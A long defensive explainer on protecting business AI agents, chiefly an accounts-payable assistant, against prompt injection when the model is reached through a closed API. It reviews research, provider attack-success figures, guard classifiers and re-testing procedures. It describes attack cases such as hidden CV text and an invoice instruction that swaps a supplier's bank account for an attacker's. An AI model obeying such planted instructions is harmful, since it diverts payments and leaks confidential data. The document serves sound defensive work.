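# Defending Business Systems Against Prompt Injection When the Model Is Reached Through a Closed API

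## Prompt injection and the limits of a closed model

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator did not authorise. Most companies that use a language model do not own it. They buy access from the provider that trained it, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, through a closed API. This interface accepts inputs and returns outputs, but the provider keeps the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and internal states. The deployer, the company that builds or runs a business system on the model, supplies the instructions, data and tools. Many such systems are agents, in which the model chooses and makes tool calls (requests that ordinary software do something, such as query a database or send an email). A stray instruction in an agent's data can therefore cause an action as well as incorrect text.

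Prompt injection is direct when the person talking to the model writes the offending text, as when a customer tries to argue a support chatbot out of its rules. It is indirect when the text is in something the model reads, such as an email, a file or a web page, so the attacker needs no access to the system. David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a job candidate who hides text in a CV so that a recruiter's CV-scoring model approves it. A business that connects a model to its mail and documents is most at risk from indirect injection, because anyone can send it mail.

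### One stream of tokens

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens (short pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The operator's instruction, the user's question, a supplier's email and the result of a database query all pass through the same embedding table and join one sequence, from which the model predicts the next token. Providers tag each part of the sequence with a role, such as system, user or tool, and train models to give some roles more authority than others. But the model has to learn what the tags mean, and nothing in its architecture enforces them.

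Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how reliably role tags determine which role a model perceives. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the tags of five roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. On a real conversation, however, it still responded to style. Text written in the style of one role scored 85% for that role under the correct tags. When the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in another role's tags, the text still scored 85% for the original role and only 2% for the tagged one. The degree of confusion also predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate was 2% where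 the classifier found the least confusion and 70% where it found the most.

In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove that a model cannot fully separate instructions from data. They consider an ideal judge who sees one internal representation and must say whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The judge's lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 (the two sets of representations have the same distribution) to 1 (they never overlap). At TV = 0.9, the judge still errs in 5% of cases. Raw embeddings are certain to overlap somewhat, because instructions and invoices share words such as "you" and "should". For the deeper hidden states, which feed the decision to call a tool, Pant and colleagues assume overlap without proving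 it, so this preprint by independent researchers is better read as a careful argument than as a settled result. They add that an attacker can encode the same content in endlessly many ways, and that no finite training set can guarantee that the model treats them all equally. Their result does not cover systems in which something outside the model authorises tool calls, and it gives no estimate of how often attacks work.

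Prompt wording alone therefore gives a deployer only limited protection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practice that creates no hard boundary, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) classes most current attempts at separation as best-effort heuristics. Some warnings even make attacks more successful, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*. They tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on InjecAgent, a benchmark that plants instructions in the results of tool calls. When the prompt included a reminder not to obey instructions in the data, the success rate of attacks rose on all four models, in the worst case from 29.6% to 42.2%. Restating the user's task after the data lowered the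 rates to between 3.3% and 21.4%. These are small models, and larger commercial ones may well respond differently to the same reminder.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Prompt injection has no equivalent of the fix for SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Security teams often group the two together, which David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, thinks is dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A database executes commands and stores or compares values. With parameterised queries, the developer sends the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database can never interpret the input as a command, which fixes the fault at its root. A language model has no such built-in separation between instructions and data, because it only ever predicts the next token. Detecting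 injections, training models to favour instructions over data and marking the data as data are all ways of adding a distinction that the technology does not itself make.

He instead compares prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which a less privileged party tricks a privileged component into acting on its behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", so the deployer has to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack and accept some remaining risk. If the business cannot tolerate that risk, the task may be a poor use for a language model.

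The deployer should assume that a successful injection is as bad as handing the attacker the model's tools directly, and should rely on safeguards that are not language models. It should distrust lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can keep rephrasing, and any product whose seller claims to stop prompt injection altogether. It should also log failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and the early ones leave traces. David C passes on a rule that Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at in an online discussion: when a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's.

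David C hedges his central claim that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be, and history gives some reason for patience. Pant and colleagues prefer a comparison with buffer overflows, where an attacker's data ends up running as code in a computer's memory. Containing those took about three decades of layered measures in hardware, operating systems and programming languages. David C groups buffer overflows with SQL injection, as flaws with a structural fix. The two accounts barely differ on what to do now, since both recommend enforcement outside the model.

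### An accounts-payable assistant

A company's accounts payable department pays its suppliers, working from documents that outsiders write. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists agents for such a department that capture invoices from PDFs and images, validate them against purchase orders and contracts, and propose and execute payments. A more modest assistant might read supplier emails and PDFs, look up vendor records and propose payments for a clerk to approve.

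A printing firm emails an invoice for £4,200. At data intake, a connector (software that fetches material from a source) collects the email from a shared mailbox and extracts the PDF's text, including any too small or too pale for a clerk to notice. At prompt assembly, the application combines the company's standing instructions, the email and the invoice into one prompt. It sends the prompt to the provider, through a gateway if the company runs one. A gateway is a server between the application and the model API that all requests pass through. The model replies with a tool call to retrieve the printing firm's vendor record. The application runs the query, adds the record to the prompt and calls the model again, so the data passes through assembly and any gateway a second time. The model then returns a tool call that proposes a payment, with a payee, an account number, an amount and a date.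 Finally, it outputs a summary for the clerk and a draft reply to the supplier.

Now suppose the invoice carries an injection. *A2AS* (2025) sketches this very case, in which a hidden instruction makes a finance assistant swap the vendor's bank account for the attacker's, and staff cannot be relied on to check every invoice at scale. A defence can sit at each of the five places:

- At data intake, the connector can discard text that a human reader would not see.
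- At prompt assembly, the application can attach a provenance label, a record of where a piece of data came from and how far the company trusts it.
- At the gateway, a guard, meaning a separate classifier or model that allows or blocks text, can inspect the whole prompt and the reply.
- At the tool call, a policy engine, ordinary software that applies fixed rules without asking a model, can refuse any account number that differs from the vendor record.
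- At the output, a check can stop a reply that would send one supplier's bank details to another. Such a movement of confidential data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration.

Some harmful emails contain nothing that looks like an injection. A message may state that the finance director has already approved a change of bank account, and if that is true, the assistant should act on it. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) built pairs of business emails that differed in one clause, which in one email of each pair claimed an authority the user had not granted. They tested two versions of Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, on 8,400 emails. The two versions had AUROC scores of 0.43 and 0.59. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random suspect email above a random neutral one, and guessing gives 0.5. The test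 is hard for Prompt Guard, because Meta trained it on cruder material and it receives only the email, but fraudsters write to accounts departments in this same style.

The paper argues more broadly that any rule strict enough to reject every false claim will also reject some true ones, because the assistant cannot check claims when it makes its decision. Willison and Bista's rule has the same problem. A supplier has no right to create payments in its customer's books, so on a strict reading, the rule bars an assistant that has just opened a supplier's invoice from proposing a payment, even though that is the assistant's job. The company can solve this by verifying the sensitive field elsewhere, either against the vendor record or by calling a number it already had on file.

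### What a closed API withholds

The deployer of this assistant sends text and receives text. Much of the research on defences supposes more access than that.

Defences that train the model need access to its weights. StruQ and SecAlign both fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on new examples. In StruQ, some of the examples contain planted instructions, and the model learns to answer the original request anyway. SecAlign trains the model to prefer the answer to the user's request and penalises the answer to the injection. On TaskTracker, a benchmark of 31,000 samples, Chen and colleagues measured average attack success rates of 0.20% to 0.51% for training defences of this kind, compared with more than 11% for defences written into the prompt. But Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* that an outside company cannot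 apply such training defences to a proprietary model.

How much the deployer loses by this depends on the attack. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an email assistant permission to read and summarise but not to reply, then showed it emails that claimed false authority. An ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model replied in 54.0% of cases, while the SecAlign version of the same model replied in 88.2%. Neither model sent anything when tested on about 4,300 injections of a more conventional kind.

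Other detectors need the model's hidden states, or activations, which a closed API does not return. TaskTracker looks for shifts in these activations, and Attention Tracker measures how strongly the model attends to different parts of its input. The role classifier of Ye and colleagues also needs hidden states. A deployer could run one of these detectors on its own open model, but the detector would then monitor a different model from the one that proposes the payments.

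Chen and colleagues' DefensiveTokens come closest to a defence that deployers could switch on themselves. They are five artificial tokens placed before the prompt, with embeddings optimised to make the model ignore planted instructions without changing its weights. They reduced the average attack success rate on TaskTracker to 0.24%, but against attacks that were themselves optimised with full access to the model, the rate fell only from 95.2% to 48.8%. Deployers can't produce these embeddings by entering ordinary text. On one Llama model, the sum of their absolute values averaged 4,332, against 34 for tokens in the normal vocabulary. Someone with access to the whole model has to compute them, and the API has to accept them, so deployers can use them only if the provider releases them.

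Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service, a possible way round these limits. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private variant and serves it through the same API. OpenAI, however, is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning. It stopped organisations new to the service from creating fine-tuning jobs on 7 May 2026, and will stop existing customers on 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned variants also retire on the same date as the model underneath them, so a company that trains one for security has to repeat the training and testing on each successor. Such training can also lower the quality of a model's answers. When Chen and colleagues applied full StruQ training to Falcon3, a small open model, the share of its answers that an automated judge preferred to a reference model's fell from 30.7% to 25.3%. The other models they tested lost far less, but a deployer cannot know beforehand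 how much its own model will lose. Many deployers will reasonably decide that teaching a model to resist injection is the provider's job.

### How much of the workflow a defence changes

The deployer's remaining options differ considerably in how much they disrupt a working system, so it helps to group them into three levels of change.

The lightest change is at the gateway, where the company redirects its traffic and leaves the application alone. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) pointed an assistant that triages security alerts at a proxy (a gateway that imitates the model's own interface) without changing the application's code. The proxy has a model check each prompt and each answer, so a request that passes takes three model calls in sequence instead of one. The gateway also receives the printing firm's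 invoice only after the application has merged it with the company's own instructions. Unless something upstream marked the boundary between them, the gateway has to infer from the wording which part came from whom.

A data-path change, such as cleaning documents or attaching provenance labels, alters the connectors or the way the application assembles its prompts. Developers have to modify code for each source, but they do so at a point where it is still possible to tell whether a piece of text came from an outside supplier or the vendor database.

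The heaviest grade is a redesign, which changes what the agent may do or who has to approve it. The company might split the assistant so that the part reading invoices cannot call tools, or require a second clerk to approve every new bank account. Wang and colleagues consider defences built into the architecture strong on security, but note that they demand work from developers and break tasks that depend on data influencing what the agent does next. Extra approval steps take staff time and protect the company only if staff check what they approve.

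The grade describes how disruptive a defense is, and a defense that causes little disruption can still be strong. For example, a rule that compares two account numbers at the tool call may take an afternoon to write and stop an attack that every upstream filter has missed.

### Why a one-off review expires

A company with a fixed archive might avoid most of this by inspecting its data once and connecting the model only to what it found clean. But what flows through the accounts-payable pipeline keeps changing in kind as well as in content. Purchasing signs up new suppliers every month, and each brings authors nobody has vetted. One supplier switches from PDFs to scanned images, and a check that reads only the text layer can no longer read the invoice. Another starts updating its own address and contact fields through a web portal, so the vendor record, which everyone thinks of as internal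 data, now contains text that an outsider typed. Someone then connects the assistant to the contract archive or gives it a tool for answering supplier queries. Text that was harmless when the assistant could only summarise becomes dangerous once the assistant can send mail.

A one-time review covers only the documents, formats and tools in use at the time, so it misses a malicious invoice that arrives the next day. The model also changes, at times the deployer does not control. OpenAI will shut down the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, and the deployer will have to test the named successor against the same injections. Guards need upkeep too. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), an account of a guard in production use, describes this upkeep as a continuing operational process rather than a single development task. Any defence a company picks therefore has to run on every item as it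 arrives, and someone has to keep testing it.

### Measuring errors

Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 emails and documents in a month, 20 of which contain an attack, and the company puts a guard in front of the model.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Legitimate items | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |

The miss rate is the share of attacks that the defence lets through, here 2 in 20, or 10%. The false-block rate is the share of legitimate items that it blocks, here 100 in 9,980, or about 1%. Researchers often report recall, the share of attacks caught, which is 100% minus the miss rate. Legitimate items outnumber attacks by about 500 to one, so even a 1% false-block rate means that only 18 of the 118 items in the quarantine folder are attacks. Staff who find a real invoice behind five alerts in six may soon stop reading the alerts carefully.

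The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim against the whole system. Suppose 2 of 20 attacks pass the guard, the model ignores one, and the other ends in a payment to the attacker. The guard's miss rate is 10%, but the attack success rate is 5%. If a policy engine had blocked that payment because the account number was unfamiliar, the attack success rate would have been zero and the guard's miss rate would still have been 10%. Figures for a guard alone therefore cannot be compared directly with figures for a complete system.

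The proxy of Koutidis and colleagues caught 189 of 200 attack records, a miss rate of 5.5%, and blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines, a false-block rate of 0.1%. With only one false block in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be as high as half a per cent. Log lines are also much more uniform than supplier correspondence, so a company would need to measure again on its own mail.

All these figures come from a fixed set of attacks, but a real attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, twenty attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). The chance can be higher in an adaptive attack, where the attacker uses the defence's response to each failed attempt to improve the next.

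## What OpenAI and Anthropic supply with the model

A company that adds no defence of its own still gets the resistance the provider trained into the model, and sometimes checks the provider runs alongside it. OpenAI and Anthropic publish attack success rates in system cards, their reports on how they tested a new model. Those rates have fallen sharply over the past year, but the lowest are often for the provider's own products, and a company that uses the same model through the API may face a much higher rate.

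### Ranking text by authority

The idea of training a model to rank its inputs goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a 2024 paper by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI. They ranked the operator's system message above user messages, and user messages above tool results, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to respect that order. The model learned to follow lower-ranked instructions that were compatible with higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted. The researchers treated any instruction inside a web page or tool result as a conflict. An assistant trained this way should report what an invoice contains and ignore any instructions in it.

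OpenAI has since added a developer level between system and user, so a deployer's instructions rank below OpenAI's own and above those of the deployer's customers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), training now also includes an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which looks for malicious instructions that work. The model trains against them while still having to complete legitimate tasks. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude ranks Anthropic first, then the business deploying the model, then the user, and tells Claude to treat instructions found in documents as information.

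The ranking helps little when text arrives under the wrong role. A clerk who pastes a supplier's email into a chat window gives the supplier's words the rank of a user. This appears to be a weak point of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection evaluation, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) traces the decline to text that staff paste in themselves, and Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, has a section on marking pasted text. The summary in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that the model resists injection better than Opus 5, and a deployer who read only that would miss this weakness.

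The accounts-payable application can create the same problem as the clerk if it copies the text of each invoice into the user's message, because the supplier's text then has the same authority as the clerk's. Passing the invoice to the model as a tool result instead gives it the lowest rank, and for many applications this is a small change to the code.

### The latest published figures

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attack tools, tested it on a fixed set of 1,810 attacks from its Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena. The tasks covered coding, tool use and computer use, in which an agent operates programs through the screen. OpenAI estimates the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds at 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint", which suggests that the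 model had some protection beyond its ordinary training. OpenAI does not define the term alongside the result, so an API customer can't be sure of getting the same protection.

OpenAI's internal tests show better results. Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks, averaged over individual queries, up from 96.23%, and 99.99% of attempts by users to override higher-ranked instructions. But these tests rely on GPT-Red, and OpenAI trained Astra with the same approach, so the Gray Swan result is probably a better guide to how well the model resists outside attackers.

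For Anthropic, the July figures for Opus 5 give a cautious estimate of how Opus 5.5 performs, since the newer model did at least as well on the reported tests. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures from the Opus 5 system card. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15. The rates for the previous model, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. These attacks also came from a prepared benchmark, so they did not adapt to the model. On 1 September, three weeks before releasing Opus 5.5, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on this benchmark (*System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 2026). Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.1 directly, but Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, has identical weights.

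The two providers' figures are hard to compare exactly. Anthropic's card lists a rate of 20.0% within 15 attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI's lists 27.0%. The difference could come from the selection of attacks, the model's settings or the version tested, and OpenAI warns that its comparison values may come from later versions of older models. Anthropic's lead is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Astra's 8.5% is more than four times Opus 5's 2.0%, a much larger gap than the factor of about 1.4 between the two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

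A company that picks a cheaper model may get less resistance to prompt injection. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 improved but remains weaker than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's test.

The type of task can matter more than the choice of model. VentureBeat, citing the system card, reported that Opus 4.6, from February 2026, withstood all 200 injection attempts in a constrained coding environment without outside safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An assistant that fetches vendor records through one narrow tool probably gives an attacker fewer openings than one that clicks through a supplier's web portal. The company should therefore look for the published figure for the set-up closest to its own, and be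 somewhat wary of an average over coding, tool use and computer use.

### Protection that stays in the provider's products

Browser tests show that safeguards outside the model can account for much of a low attack success rate. According to VentureBeat, attackers hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and in 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios with Auto Mode, a protection in Anthropic's own products, but 3.7% succeeded without it. Even with Auto Mode, the true rate may not be zero, because a rate of about 2% could produce no successes in 129 scenarios.

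Anthropic ran a more demanding test on its Chrome extension, with an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. With the same model, the extension's original safeguards lowered the rate only to 7.6%, and an improved set lowered it to 1.4%. Anthropic built these safeguards for its extension, so a company that builds its own browser agent through the API should plan on a rate close to 8.0%.

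Several of OpenAI's protections are also tied to its products. Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands before they run, is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Blockchain News describes a check called Safe Url, which stops an agent from sending conversation data to a third party until the user has seen the data and agreed. Safe Url covers ChatGPT's browser, research and app features. A deployer could write a similar check for the output stage but would also have to maintain it.

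One OpenAI protection does seem to reach API customers. The company says it monitors all tool-using activity in Astra's external deployment for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that go against what the model's users or OpenAI intend. Such behaviour overlaps only partly with prompt injection. A monitor without access to the printing firm's real account number may be unable to distinguish a payment to a fraudster from routine work.

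Deployers can easily copy some product features, such as the confirmation policy OpenAI gives its agents. The policy is a set of written instructions on when to stop and ask the user, for example before a purchase. OpenAI tested it in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, where it reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. It made no real difference to Astra's rate of data exfiltration, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. These scenarios were deliberately hard, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Even with such a policy in its prompt, a deployer should keep the final approval of payments outside the model.

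Anthropic supplies a few tools that others can use. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) mentions an open-source sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what an agent can touch) and a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. Neither would do much for an accounts-payable assistant, which runs no code. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic advises developers who use Haiku 5.5 through the API to add their own safeguards.

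### Repeated attempts

Providers report attack success rates for between one and 200 attempts, and the number of attempts greatly affects how safe a model appears. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The accounts department that receives 20 attacks a month receives 240 a year. At Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2%, the formula gives a 38% chance that at least one succeeds within the year. Gray Swan's attacks are stronger than most of what arrives in a shared mailbox, so this figure probably overstates the danger from routine fraud. It also assumes the company has no other defence.

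Real attempts are not independent, and the published figures make it possible to see by how much they depart from the formula.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
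| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the predictions come from applying the formula to the published single-attempt rates. The formula overestimates the attack success rate in every row. With Anthropic's safeguards on, the last rate, measured after 200 attempts, falls to 57.1%.

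The formula overshoots because a benchmark averages over scenarios that differ in difficulty. Suppose attacks on fifty workflows succeed 1% of the time on average. If all fifty are equally weak, a hundred attempts on each will break into about 63% of them. If one workflow fails half the time and the other 49 never fail, the average is still 1%, but a hundred attempts on each will break into only that one workflow, or 2% of the total. The company that owns it is much worse off than the average suggests, since an attacker has a 75% chance of success within two attempts. A deployer can't tell from a published average whether its own workflow is the weak one.

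Adaptive attacks have the opposite effect, because p rises as the attempts go on. If p is 1% for the first 20 attempts and 5% for the next 80, the chance of at least one success is about 99%, compared with 63% if p stays at 1%. The attacker may not need to make these attempts against the company, because anyone can buy access to the same commercial model and practise on an imitation of the company's assistant. The first malicious email the company receives may therefore be one that works. Logs of failed tool calls, which David C recommends watching, would then contain no early warning.

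### When the provider replaces the model

Every figure above was measured on one version of a model under particular settings. OpenAI offers dated snapshots, whose weights stay the same, and general model names, which it can redirect to a newer snapshot. A deployer that calls a general name may end up using a model it has never tested. Calling a specific snapshot, known as pinning the version, prevents this until the provider retires that snapshot. OpenAI will retire the August 2025 version of GPT-5 in December. Anthropic's published policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. With the minimum notice, a company whose security review takes a quarter would have to start the review before the notice arrived to finish it before the retirement.

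A provider's outer safeguards can change even when the model is pinned. Anthropic says the extra safety margin in Opus 5.5's cybersecurity classifiers is temporary while it works to reduce the number of harmless requests they block. When it adjusts the classifiers, some requests will be treated differently under the same model name.

Even an upgrade that looks minor, such as the one from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, can change a lot. Anthropic expects prompts written for the old model to perform well on the new one, but it lists four API changes that can break existing software. The default effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers, drops from high to medium, and Anthropic cautions that the same effort level can mean a different amount of reasoning in different models. Developers can no longer switch reasoning off. This matters for security because, with safeguards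 on, attacks against Opus 4.8's browser agent had a success rate of 0.5% when it reasoned and zero when it did not.

The provider may also send a request to a different model. Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security. An assistant that triages security alerts could therefore get many of its answers from Opus 4.8, which Gray Swan's attacks defeat more than twice as often as they defeat Opus 5. A deployer's own injection tests might also trigger the rerouting, in which case they would measure Opus 4.8 instead of Opus 5.5.

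Before switching, the accounts department could run a re-test along these lines:

1. Keep the prompts, tools and documents as they are and change only the model. Set the effort level explicitly, and record which model answered each request.
2. Run several hundred past invoices that contain no attack, and count correct proposals, refusals and unnecessary questions. A model that refuses to read invoices will pass every security test.
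3. Plant the company's stored injections at each point where outside text enters: the email body, the PDF, the vendor record and text pasted by a clerk. Run each one several times on both models.
4. Judge the result by the tool calls and not by the summary, since a manipulated model may describe a fraudulent payment as a routine one.
5. Repeat the run with the company's own controls switched off in a test environment, so that a strong policy engine does not hide a decline in the model.
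6. Have someone revise the attacks against the new model. Old attacks lose their value as models improve, and OpenAI has dropped two of its own injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time.
7. Let the new model process live invoices for a few weeks without the power to pay anyone, and compare its proposals with those of the old one.

The company should set the pass mark before testing and run enough attacks to tell whether the model meets it. If none of 300 varied attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.2% would take about 1,500 attacks, again with no successes. If two of 200 attacks succeed on the old model and six of 200 on the new one, the difference could easily be chance, so the company should run more tests before deciding whether to switch.

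## Ready-made filters in front of the model

A company that wants more protection than its provider supplies can filter its traffic with a guard at the gateway. If the guard detects an injection, the gateway returns a standard refusal and the model never receives the text. Otherwise the gateway forwards the request, and a guard may also check the reply before the application receives it. A plain filter accepts or rejects the whole item, but some products remove the offending passage and let the rest through.

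### A small classifier or another model call

One kind of guard is a small classifier trained on texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. It reads each new text in one pass and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The deployer picks a threshold, and the gateway blocks any text that scores above it. With 86 million parameters, the larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is small enough to run on a company's own server. Maiorano (2026), in *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors*, timed it at 74 milliseconds per question.

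Such classifiers read only a short stretch of text at a time. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) describes a test in which a classifier from the security company Protect AI flagged all three blatant attacks included as a check, but none of 19 bundles of files that contained subtler ones. The test cut each bundle off after 512 tokens, less than a page of text, so the classifier may never have reached the attack. A gateway can split a long document and check every piece, but each piece adds another chance of a false block. If the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless 20-piece contract about 2% of the time (1 − 0.999²⁰).

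The other kind of guard asks a language model a question, such as whether a text tries to give the assistant orders. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, can run such checks, called rails, before and after the main model. The deployer can change what counts as an attack by rewriting the question, without training anything. Because the answer is usually yes or no, the deployer adjusts the guard's strictness through the wording instead of through a threshold, as with a classifier. These guards are slower than classifiers. *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) gives roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds per check for guards that generate text, and 35 to 50 for those that classify in a single pass.

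### Three calls instead of one

The security-log proxy of Koutidis and colleagues uses NeMo Guardrails with few changes to its standard prompts. Its input check must let through log lines that describe an attack, such as a failed login, and block those that contain instructions for the assistant. The underlying model alone recognised 50 of the 200 attack records, and the proxy raised recall from 25.0% to 94.5%. The proxy used the same model, so the improvement probably came from better prompting. For instance, the input check's prompt mentions encoded text, and the proxy caught all 15 attacks that used one common encoding, while the model alone caught two.

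Median latency rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, and one request in twenty took more than 27 seconds. The calls have to run in sequence because a request must pass the input check before it reaches the main model, and the output check can't begin until the main model has finished its answer. Blocked requests, which need only the first call, took about half a second, so most of the 14 seconds seems to come after the input check. The 0.31-second baseline is unusually low because the bare model gave only a one-word verdict. An assistant that already writes long answers would slow down by a smaller factor, though perhaps by as many seconds. The test ran on a single Apple computer, and faster hardware would shorten the delay.

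An agent incurs this delay several times per task. The accounts-payable assistant calls the model three times for each invoice, and turning on both checks raises the total to nine calls. At the proxy's median speed, the clerk would wait about 42 seconds per invoice.

Koutidis and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the delay. They first added a filter of fixed patterns that undid the disguises used in 50 of the attacks. It needed no model calls and raised recall slightly, to 95.0%, but it did not speed up the typical harmless request, which still made all three calls. They then used a much smaller model to select which requests got the full check. Median latency fell to 0.18 seconds, but recall fell to 58.0% because the small model missed many attacks. When the proxy also checked everything the small model passed, recall returned to 95.0%, but the average rose to 3.64 calls per request, more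 than the proxy makes alone. They suggest merging the two checks into one call and reusing verdicts for log lines that recur. They consider the current delay acceptable where a person approves each action anyway, but too long for something like a login.

Their attacks also don't suit the job well. They took 150 prompts from three collections of harmful requests, wrote them into log lines, and disguised some to make the other 50. Many of these ask for forbidden content, which is easier to spot among log lines than a polite request to ignore one alert. Of the 11 attacks the guard missed, ten came from one collection and were ambiguous to the guard.

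### A threshold set on too few examples

Maiorano tested NeMo Guardrails and Prompt Guard 2 on the same 480 synthetic questions to a programming tutor, in English and Brazilian Portuguese. In 369 of them, a student tries to make the tutor break its rules, typically to get a finished solution. The other 111 are honest requests for help. All the attacks are direct, so the study doesn't cover instructions hidden in a document such as a supplier's invoice.

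| Guard and setting | Attacks missed | Benign questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo, balanced | 0% | 16.22% (18 of 111) |
| NeMo, permissive | 2.44% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, threshold 0.031 | 38.48% | 3.60% (4 of 111) |
| Prompt Guard 2, threshold 0.05 | 40.7% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, threshold 0.5 | 56.1% | 0% |

The main comparison uses the balanced setting, in which NeMo looks unusable for a tutor because it blocks one benign question in six. The permissive setting has the best result in the table, missing nine attacks and blocking no benign questions. Relying on that result would be risky, though, because the test included only 111 benign questions, and a guard that blocks none of them could still have a true false-block rate of 2.67%.

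Maiorano set aside a fifth of the data for calibration and chose a threshold of 0.031, which was meant to keep false blocks at or below 1%. On the remaining questions, the false-block rate was 3.60%. If the calibration data had the same mix as the rest, it held fewer than 30 benign questions, too few to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%. Raising the threshold to 0.05 would have removed the false blocks, but nobody could have known that without the test results.

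NeMo's checks ran on GPT-4.1 through Microsoft Azure, took 1.47 seconds on average and cost $12.50 per 1,000 questions. Maiorano's own filter, built mostly from word patterns and format checks, took 2.5 milliseconds and blocked no legitimate questions, but it missed 25.1% of the English attacks and 73.5% of the Portuguese ones. A company whose suppliers write in several languages should test a filter separately in each language.

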